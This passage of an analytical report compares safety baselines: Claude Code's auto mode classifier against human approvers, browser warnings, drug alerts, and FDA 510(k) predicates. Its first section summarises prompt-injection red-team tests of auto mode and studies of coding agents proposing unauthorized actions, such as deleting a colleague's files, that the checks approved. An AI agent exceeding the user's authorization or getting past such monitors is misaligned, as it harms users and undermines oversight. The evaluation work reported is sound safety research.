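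These are shares of flagged sessions, and the order could reverse among all sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of the manual sessions and 7.2 of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode's advantage disappears once its sessions are flagged about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic publishes neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so readers cannot check whether the order reverses.

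Users also chose their own mode at that time. People who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks or better backups, or they may have given the agent longer and riskier jobs, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. The comparison counts actual harm to users, but by the FDA's ranking of control groups it is weaker evidence than a comparison with random assignment.

### Attacks on auto mode

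Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test for prompt injection. The testers prepared 72 attack scenarios and ran each one 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review on, 5.83% succeeded.

That comparison takes a competitor's product as the baseline. Compared with the same models running unguarded, the result is quite different:

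| System | Success without the check | Success with the check | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models, auto mode | 0.09% | 0% | 0.09 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 19.03% | 5.83% | 13.2 points |

The unguarded Claude models already had an attack success rate of only 0.09%, or about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. Two successful attacks are too few to show whether auto mode prevents any. Nearly all of the safety in this test came from the models themselves. Auto-review left more risk than auto mode but also removed far more. Residual risk, which was lower for Claude, is the relevant measure for choosing a product, while the reduction in risk shows what the check itself contributes.

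The test had other limits. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the test did not measure how well auto mode resists an attacker who adapts to it. The company also used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into theirs. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

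Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, used an earlier version of the same product as the baseline. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones, along with advice. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, a relative reduction of about 42%. The result on the unseen set is better evidence because the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied.

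Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the design problems that the pilot exposed but gives no rates of its own. One problem is defining when a user has authorized an action, particularly during tasks that run for hours or days. That problem dominates the tests by outside researchers.

### Ambiguous instructions and hidden effects

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. The independent tests so far mostly cover accidents rather than attacks, and their results are much less favorable than Anthropic's.

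In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode soon after its launch on 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous limits. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones, so it blocked unauthorized actions about as often as authorized ones (29.7% and 31.9%). Ji and colleagues think their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

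In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three agents (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Auto mode missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's reviewer missed 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's check missed 28 of 35. The auto mode sample is small, so the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 35% to 72%. When auto mode judged the same 24 actions again, it missed 10 in one rerun and 16 in another.

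Most of these misses happened because the checks had not been given the user's limits. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, without saying that it may delete only the user's own files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the check approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. Yang and colleagues then added one statement of the limits to each request and reran the checks on the same actions.

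| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Harmless blocked, original request | Harmless blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Clearer instructions prevented the dangerous actions, so no check had to catch them. However, Yang and colleagues took the stated limits from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would write less complete ones.

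Neither team tested a human approver. On tasks like these, an attentive user knows which files are their own, an advantage the August testers lacked. Based on the first run in November, a person who caught more than 46% of such actions would do better than auto mode. The August test used obviously dangerous commands and testers who were in unfamiliar code, so its result doesn't show how users compare with auto mode on ambiguous work.

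*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did include a no-control baseline. On 682 tasks from an existing test set, harm occurred in 19.7% of runs with no approval and 14.8% with auto mode, a relative reduction of 25%. On 102 tasks that the researchers built to hide the harm inside a tool the user had asked for, the rates were 71.6% and 62.7%, a relative reduction of 12%. The second difference is nine tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. The agent also safely completed fewer of the 682 tasks with auto mode (44.0%) than with no approval (57.4%).

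These reductions are far below the 89% that the tester study found against no control, partly because the tests count different things. Every planted command in the tester study was dangerous, but on the 682 tasks the agent with no approval caused the harm in question in only about 20% of its runs. The other runs include some in which it never completed the task. The agent and the classifier also ran on models from other companies, and the runs without approval used different software from the auto mode runs, which may account for some of the difference. The choice of agent mattered more than any of the checks. With another model as the agent and no approval, the harm rate on the same 682 tasks was 52.7%.

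The researchers also tested their own system, which runs each command in a restorable copy of the workspace and checks the effects before keeping them. Used inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, it reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. The second set suits this system particularly well because it was built around harm that does not show in the text of a command. Still, a company choosing between checks should compare auto mode with a system like this, as well as with users who click "approve".

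After an outside researcher reported a successful attack on auto mode in late August, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, recommended instead that anyone at risk of attack run agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach and can be combined with auto mode. It reduces the loss from each of the classifier's misses but does not lower the miss rate.

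## Warnings and alerts: how much human approvers catch

The testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. That figure is for one kind of prompt, and people have done far better with others. Browser makers, hospitals and psychologists have studied how people respond to warnings, and found that they let through from about 7% to well over half of real dangers. The share depends on the warning's design, how many warnings people see and how rare the danger is.

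### Browser warnings

When a browser detects that a page may be dangerous, it shows a full-page warning that the user can heed or click through. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how people responded to 25.4 million of these warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox, using data from users who had agreed to share it. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

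| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware sites install harmful software, and phishing sites trick people into giving away passwords. Both browsers use the same Google list of these sites, which has hardly any false positives, so the rates in the first two rows are close to miss rates. Firefox users missed fewer than one danger in ten.

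An SSL warning means the browser could not confirm that it had a private connection to the real site. An attacker may be listening in, but a badly configured server produces the same warning. Someone who continues to a familiar site with an expired certificate may be right to do so. Akhawe and Felt could not separate attacks from false alarms, so Chrome's 70.2% clickthrough rate does not measure how often users missed a real attack.

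Chrome users were about twice as likely as Firefox users to click through an SSL warning, and some of that gap comes from what each browser counted. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning has a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, including PayPal, so its figure leaves out warnings that people would probably have heeded. That omission could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The number of clicks required probably explains little of the gap. Firefox users needed three clicks to get past an SSL warning and Chrome users needed one, but Chrome's malware warning took more clicks than Firefox's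 and people still clicked through it more often.

Warning design explains part of the rest. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues) reports that when Google briefly showed Chrome users a version of Firefox's warning, the share who turned back rose to 44%. Google then redesigned its own warning, with simpler wording, a bright blue button for leaving, and a link for continuing that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". In a test on randomly assigned users, 30.9% turned back with the old warning, 32.1% with the new wording in the old layout, and 58.3% with the new wording and layout together. Click-throughs fell from 69.1% to 41.7%, a relative reduction of 40%, and nearly all of it came from the layout. After the public release, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

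Users did not become much better at recognizing danger, though. On a survey question with two possible answers, 49% of people who read the new wording correctly said what might happen if they ignored the warning, up from 38% with the old wording, but guessing would score 50%. Felt and colleagues also could not tell which warnings came from real attacks. A layout that steers everyone toward leaving presumably stops more attacks, but it also turns more people away from harmless sites.

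Repetition also seems to matter. The most common SSL error in Chrome, a certificate from an unrecognized issuer, made up 56% of the warnings. Users clicked through 81.8% of these, typically in about 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates were about a third as common, and users clicked through 57.4% of them, typically in about 2.7 seconds. Technical skill did not reliably help. Linux users, whom Akhawe and Felt take to be more technical on average, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users clicked through 8.9%.

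Earlier laboratory studies, mostly of older SSL warnings, had often found click-through rates above 55%. Part of the difference came from the laboratory setting. In a 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues, which Akhawe and Felt describe, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. The test setting may also have raised the miss rate of Anthropic's testers.

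### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital's computer system, the software compares the order with the patient's records and may show an alert, which the doctor can usually override. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drugs that interact badly. They estimate that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, though the rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90%.

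An override is often the right decision, even though these rates look like those of someone who approves out of habit. The patient may have taken the combination before without trouble, or the doctor may plan to monitor the patient. To separate justified overrides from mistakes, researchers usually ask pharmacists or doctors to review the records. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) collects 23 studies of overrides. In one of them, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode one alert more often than the other but handled it better. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

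| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides, as a share of all alerts | Miss rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% | 22% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53% | 57% |

The miss rates here are minimums because they are calculated as if every alert that doctors accepted warned of a real danger. If some of those alerts were false alarms, the doctors caught fewer dangers and the true miss rates are higher.

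In other studies of interaction alerts, the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed with one another, so the range probably reflects differences between the hospitals' alerts and between the studies' criteria. An override is not necessarily wrong even when the alert is labelled "very severe". In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts with that label, but pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. About half of the alerts were for the same combination of two kinds of blood thinner.

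Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues collected looked for adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides, and all five found an increase. But a dangerous drug combination usually causes no injury. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, a study of five Australian hospitals, found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (0.5%) harmed a patient. A hospital that treated its override rate as a rate of harm would greatly overstate the risk.

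### When the danger is rare

Even people who are looking for a danger miss it more often when it is rare. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched a series of images for a target, much as airport screeners search bags for weapons. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

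That difference is large enough to reverse a comparison. The automatic check in the opening example misses 15 of 100 dangerous actions. Suppose a company's human reviewers do as well as Wolfe's participants. If the company tests them on a set in which half the actions are dangerous, the check misses about twice as many dangerous actions as they do. If 1% of the actions are dangerous, as in the example, the check misses half as many as they do.

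Dangerous requests that make up one in several hundred are about as rare as cancers in North American breast screening, where there are three or four for every 1,000 women screened, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies which found that trained radiologists and airport screeners, as well as drivers watching for hazards, are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare.

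People's tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was showing bursts of images in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that people became readier to report a target rather than better at seeing one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

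A second reviewer might help if the two work separately. *Errors in visual search* suggests that misses of clearly visible targets are almost entirely random. If so, when each reviewer misses 30% of targets, a second one searching independently would catch 70% of what the first missed, cutting the combined miss rate to 9%. The failure of Wolfe's pairs is a reason for caution, since people who know someone else is looking may search less carefully.

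A permission prompt shows the whole command, so an approver has less to search for than someone searching an image, and the 30% should not be used as an estimate for approvers. But wandering attention can cause misses in both tasks, and Anthropic's testers also missed more as their sessions went on.

### Is a bad prompt a fair baseline?

Anthropic's August comparison is based on the view that a safeguard should be measured against what people actually do. A critic could reply that outperforming a badly designed prompt proves little, and that the fair comparison is with fewer or better prompts.

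Some of the evidence favors Anthropic's view. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* found that doctors still overrode most alerts after hospitals greatly reduced the number. Simpler wording in Chrome's warnings hardly changed what users did. Anyone who says a better prompt would solve the problem needs to have tested one.

But some redesigns have worked. Chrome's new layout cut click-throughs by 40%. *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a news item from the nurse leaders' association AONL, describes a randomized trial in nine intensive care units. When the software showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations, staff gave 12% fewer of those combinations. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts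 stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2%, and reminders about 1%. The levels also covered problems of different severity, so alert design explains only part of the difference.

For coding agents, an improvement like Chrome's would not be enough to match auto mode. A redesign that cut the testers' 86% miss rate by 40% would leave it at 52%, nearly five times auto mode's 11%. A prompt that worked as well as Firefox's malware warning would miss about 7%, fewer than auto mode. But people have good reason to heed malware warnings, because Google's list of dangerous sites is nearly always right, whereas most permission prompts concern harmless actions.

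A coding agent could have similarly reliable prompts only if an automatic check first chose which actions to ask about. The person could then approve harmless actions that the check had flagged, but could also approve dangerous ones. If the check missed 11% of dangerous actions and people approved 7% of the dangerous actions it flagged, the total miss rate would be 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.07, or about 17%. The check alone would miss fewer dangerous actions but block more harmless ones. The critic's fewer, better prompts are a strong baseline, but that baseline already includes an automatic check.

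A company deciding whether to replace its current approval prompts should still compare the new check with those prompts, preferably using its own staff's miss rate. A developer who claims that a machine reviews actions better than people needs more evidence, and should also test people with a carefully designed prompt.

### What to report about a human baseline

The same problem affects tests that compare AI models with people. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the human baselines in such tests are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims of "super-human" performance. They turned their recommendations for designing, running and reporting a human baseline into a checklist, and used it to identify shortcomings across 115 existing baselines.

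For a study of approvers, that kind of transparency means reporting at least who took part, how expert they were, what incentive they had to be careful, how much time they had and what tools or information they could use. These details mattered in the browser studies, where Linux and Windows users responded differently to the same warning, and people using their own passwords were more careful than people playing a role. People may also not see the information available to them. Firefox put the technical explanation of an SSL error behind a link, and Akhawe and Felt recorded no users opening it. Wolfe's results are a reason to report the share of cases that were dangerous as well.

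*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a separate standard for reporting tests of AI models, asks for several of the same things. A developer should state how many people took part, how it recruited them, and what qualifications and resources they had. It should also report any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

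Many reports fall well short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that work with images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. For the other 48, a reader cannot tell whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes per question.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

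For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate for overseers and no test for measuring one. Its duty on automation bias also relies heavily on awareness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, though Article 14 does call for appropriate interface tools. Chrome's experiment supports the concern about awareness, because better wording improved people's understanding of the threat but barely changed their behavior, while the new layout changed their behavior a great deal.

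These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set new dates in July. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for use by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

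## Medical devices: equivalence to a product already on the market

For most new medical devices in the United States, the baseline is another product. The maker usually has to show the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. About 98% of the devices that need FDA review before sale go through this process, called 510(k) after a section of the law (Shapiro, 2014, *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*). Nearly all the others go through premarket approval, in which the maker has to provide reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, regardless of what else is on sale.

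### How the FDA decides

The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the decision as a flowchart, condensed here.

| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the predicate legally marketed? | Go to step 2 | Not equivalent |
| 2 | Do both devices have the same intended use? | Go to step 3 | Not equivalent |
| 3 | Do they have the same technology? | Equivalent | Go to step 4 |
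| 4 | Do the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness? | Not equivalent | Go to step 5 |
| 5 | Are the test methods acceptable, and do the data show equivalence? | Equivalent | Not equivalent |

In one of the FDA's examples, a company wants to sell a knee implant with a new coating. Its predicate is a legally marketed knee implant with the same use but a different coating. The coatings differ chemically, so the review moves to step 4. The new coating might irritate tissue or weaken the implant's hold, but those concerns also applied to the predicate's coating, so the FDA finds that the new coating raises no different questions. At step 5, the company can use test methods from a hip implant that already has the new coating.

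Step 1 is easy to pass. A predicate can be any device sold before May 28, 1976, when Congress passed the first comprehensive device law, as long as the FDA does not require premarket approval for it. It can also be a device that the FDA has since moved out of the highest risk class, or one that the FDA cleared through 510(k). A device is ineligible if the FDA removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. A device that its maker withdrew voluntarily remains eligible, even if the reason was safety.

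At step 2, a surgical tool cleared for external wounds may have a new intended use if the maker wants to sell it for use inside the body, where infection is a greater risk. At step 4, a laser for cutting embryos is not equivalent to a mechanical cutter, because the laser produces heat that could damage the embryo and the mechanical cutter does not. The FDA rarely rejects a device at this step. If it does, the maker must apply for premarket approval or, for some novel lower-risk devices, use the De Novo route. A maker whose device fails at step 5 for lack of data can resubmit with more data.

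The FDA may request only the minimum information it needs to decide whether a device is equivalent to one already on the market. It starts with a description of the device, then considers laboratory tests, then animal studies, and asks for data from patients if those are not enough. In 2014 its main device office was asking for such data in fewer than 10% of submissions.

### What clearance means

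When the FDA clears a device, it has found the device to be as safe and effective as its predicate, but has not separately established that the device is safe. The difference mattered to Lora Lohr, who needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed in 1990. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the part that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared that model in 1982 as equivalent to older leads. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the agency told the maker at the time that clearance was not an endorsement of the lead's safety.

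The Court also explained why Congress had set up the process. The 1976 law let existing devices stay on sale until the FDA could review them. If every new competitor had needed full approval first, the makers of the old devices would have had a monopoly, and improvements would have reached patients slowly. So Congress also allowed the sale of new devices that were equivalent to existing ones. By the 1980s, the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a premarket approval.

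Medtronic, the maker, argued that federal regulation barred Lohr's lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court let her negligent design claim go ahead, and the official summary of its decision describes the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". In a separate case, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the FDA considers only equivalence, "regardless of how unsafe or ineffective the grandfathered device happens to be".

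The FDA later asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the process. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that clearance is not a finding that a device is safe or effective, because nobody had systematically assessed the pre-1976 devices from which all the later ones descend. It also found that the comparison rarely stopped a device with new technology. Of the submissions for such devices that the FDA decided between 2005 and 2007, 99.5% succeeded. The report recommended replacing 510(k).

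In its 2014 guidance, the FDA gives clearance somewhat more weight. It says it relies in part on its earlier determination that there is reasonable assurance of the predicate's safety and effectiveness. But for the oldest devices, according to the Institute of Medicine, that determination covered types of device, which expert panels sorted into risk classes without assessing the clinical safety of individual products. The Institute's committee accepted that decades of continued use give some confidence in the old devices. That is reasonable for devices that doctors still use, but it does not help when they have abandoned the predicate.

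### The ancestry of a hip implant

The best-known example is the ASR XL, a DePuy hip implant in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. By 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales was reporting that about 13% of patients needed revision surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip implants combined. DePuy recalled the ASR XL worldwide that year.

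*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA documents to trace the implant's chain of predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 versions of the hip socket component. The chain ended at the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash, three metal-on-metal hips sold before 1976. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008, because patients needed revision surgery much more often than with other hips.

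The chain also obscured the fact that the implant combined features in a new way. DePuy claimed equivalence for the implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its ball. Each feature resembled one in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". The FDA uses that term more narrowly, for cases where a maker takes the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another with a different intended use. Its 2014 guidance prohibits this but lets makers combine features from several predicates that share an intended use.

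The ASR XL was clearly worse than the baseline of all hip implants. About 130 in 1,000 patients would need revision surgery within five years, compared with roughly 30 in 1,000 for hip implants in general. A randomized trial against an ordinary implant, with about 120 patients in each group, would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, but it would have taken five years to complete. Australia's joint registry, which compared the ASR with other conventional hips, already showed the high revision rate after nine months, so some warning might have come sooner.

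Metal-on-metal hips were in the FDA's highest risk class, for which Congress had always intended premarket approval. The FDA let them use 510(k) as a temporary arrangement, which lasted until it began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016. Redberg told UCSF (2013) that devices can get even premarket approval without a randomized trial.

Some surgical meshes, like some hip implants, have little public evidence behind them. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked at 11 meshes, each with more than 100 descendants, and found no publicly available clinical data for any of them. Two dated from before 1976, six had no summary in the FDA's database, and the summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results.

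### Recalled predicates and later recalls

Two studies published in January 2023 tested whether devices whose predicates had problems were more likely to have problems themselves. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) started with 156 devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, of which 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Devices cleared with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a later Class I recall (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4).

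According to *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* (Herper, 2023), the FDA responded in absolute terms, saying that fewer than 150 recalls in five years should be compared with the more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway. That is about one recall per 800 devices, although the total covers several decades of devices, many of which may no longer be on sale.

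The two figures are compatible. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* estimates that a 510(k) device has a 0.9% chance of a Class I recall within nine years. If a recalled predicate multiplied that chance by 6.4, it would be 5.8%. Most such devices would still not have a Class I recall in that time, but a hospital choosing between two similar pumps would want to know which one had the recalled predicate.

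*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) covers 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, and counts both Class I recalls and the less serious Class II. Of these devices, 11.4% had a recall by the end of 2020. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices that cited none. But only 0.8% of devices, about 280, cited that many. Even if these predicates caused the whole difference, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices. The 5.3% of devices that cited one or two such predicates might add some more. A ban on citing recalled predicates would therefore prevent only a small share of recalls, though it might still be worthwhile because it would affect so few devices.

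Neither study shows that the predicate was the cause. Some kinds of device, such as complicated pumps, probably have more recalls in every generation. Matching removes some of that difference, but only for the characteristics the researchers could match on.

Everhart and colleagues also found that devices had slightly fewer recalls when their newest predicate was older. One likely reason is that faults in a recent predicate have had less time to emerge. Covington's *FDA Proposes Significant Shift to 510(k) Process in Draft Guidance* (2023) describes a plan the FDA announced in 2018 to move makers away from old predicates. The finding complicates that plan, because a newer baseline may reflect better technology but less is known about it.

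### The arithmetic of a drifting baseline

Even if the first device in a chain was good, small losses can add up. If each generation may be worse than the last by a margin d, the total loss after k generations can reach k × d. Suppose a program that looks for tumors in scans misses 5% of them, and a regulator accepts any successor that misses up to 2 percentage points more than its predecessor. The fifth successor could then miss 15%.

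| Generation | Share of tumors missed | Increase from its predecessor | Increase from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | – | – |
| 1 | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 9% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 4 | 13% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 15% | 2 points | 10 points |

Every maker in the chain could truthfully say that its program was within the accepted margin, but the fifth program misses three times as many tumors as the original. If the margin is a proportion of the previous program's miss rate, the increases compound. If the original misses 5% of tumors and each later program may miss 20% more than the one before it, the fifth could miss 5% × 1.2⁵, or about 12.4%.

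These are worst cases, and proper testing makes them unlikely. Suppose each maker has to run a trial that gives an equally good product a 90% chance of passing. A product worse by the full margin would then pass only 2.5% of the time, so five such steps in a row would almost never happen. But a product worse by half the margin would pass about 37% of the time. Makers that fail can also change the product and try again, so slow drift is much more plausible than the worst case.

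510(k) submissions usually have no margin d to multiply. The law requires the new device to be "as safe and effective" as the predicate but sets no general numerical margin, and most submissions include no clinical trial. So nobody can calculate how much less safe or effective devices could have become over a chain of predicates like the ASR XL's.

Products can also drift upwards in quality, since companies have commercial reasons to improve them. But the standard doesn't rise when products improve, because a maker can choose any eligible predicate. If the best program on the market now misses 3% of tumors, a new one that misses 5% can still claim equivalence to the original.

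Purpose and design can drift, as well as performance. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* uses the term "predicate creep" for repeated clearances in which each device differs slightly from its predicate in material, power source or the part of the body it treats. After enough clearances, the latest device may have little in common with the first.

### How non-inferiority trials set a margin

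Drug researchers make this kind of comparison more explicitly with non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They use these trials when a placebo would be unethical, or when the new treatment has some other advantage, such as fewer side effects.

Trial designers set the margin in two steps. Suppose earlier trials found that an old drug prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients compared with a placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 14. The designers first take the lower end of the interval, 6, as a cautious estimate of the old drug's benefit. They then decide how much of that benefit the new drug must keep. Half is a common choice, which gives a margin of 3 extra deaths per 1,000.

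The new drug passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference is below the margin. Suppose the margin is 3 extra deaths per 1,000. If a trial finds 1 extra death per 1,000 with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, the drug passes. If a smaller trial finds the same difference with an interval from −2 to 4, the drug fails because the true difference could be more than 3.

Since the trial has no placebo group, it cannot show that the old drug still works. The designers have to assume that the old drug prevents at least 6 deaths per 1,000, as it did before. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption. It can fail if doctors now treat patients better in other ways, if a microbe has become resistant, or if the new trial enrolls healthier patients. If the old drug now prevents only 2 deaths per 1,000, a new drug that allows 2.9 more deaths than the old one is within the margin but worse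 than no treatment. Careless trials add to the risk, since a new drug can pass just because many patients in both groups stopped taking their drugs.

The drifting baseline is a problem here too. The first successor to pass prevents at least 3 of the 6 deaths that the original drug prevents. If the next drug is compared with that successor, again with a margin of 3 deaths, it could pass without preventing any.

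The usual remedy is to compare each new drug with the original, or with the best one now available, instead of the last one that passed. With a margin of 3 against the original, every later drug keeps at least half of the cautiously estimated benefit. Where it is ethical, researchers can add a placebo group, which tests the constancy assumption directly. They can also choose patients, doses and outcomes that match the earlier trials. Another option is a smaller margin, which requires a larger trial.

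Another option is to measure every product against the same fixed reference, as the FDA's 2014 guidance does for home blood glucose meters. The maker compares both its new meter and the predicate with an accurate laboratory instrument. The new meter still only has to match the predicate, but the comparisons with the laboratory instrument would show if successive meters were slowly getting worse.

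### AI devices and non-AI predicates

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices up to 2023, of which 668 (96.7%) reached the US market through 510(k). Only six reported a randomized trial.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024. These devices used 141 different primary predicates, 50 of which (35%) were not based on AI.

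A non-AI predicate can be a poor baseline even when the intended use is the same. Suppose an older program measures a lump after a radiologist has outlined it, and a new AI program finds the outline itself before measuring. The radiologist found the lumps for the older program, so it has no miss rate to compare with the new program's. The useful comparison is between a radiologist using the old program and a radiologist using the new one, which a test of measurement accuracy alone would not provide. A trial that measures what doctors find with and without AI, as in breast screening, comes closer.

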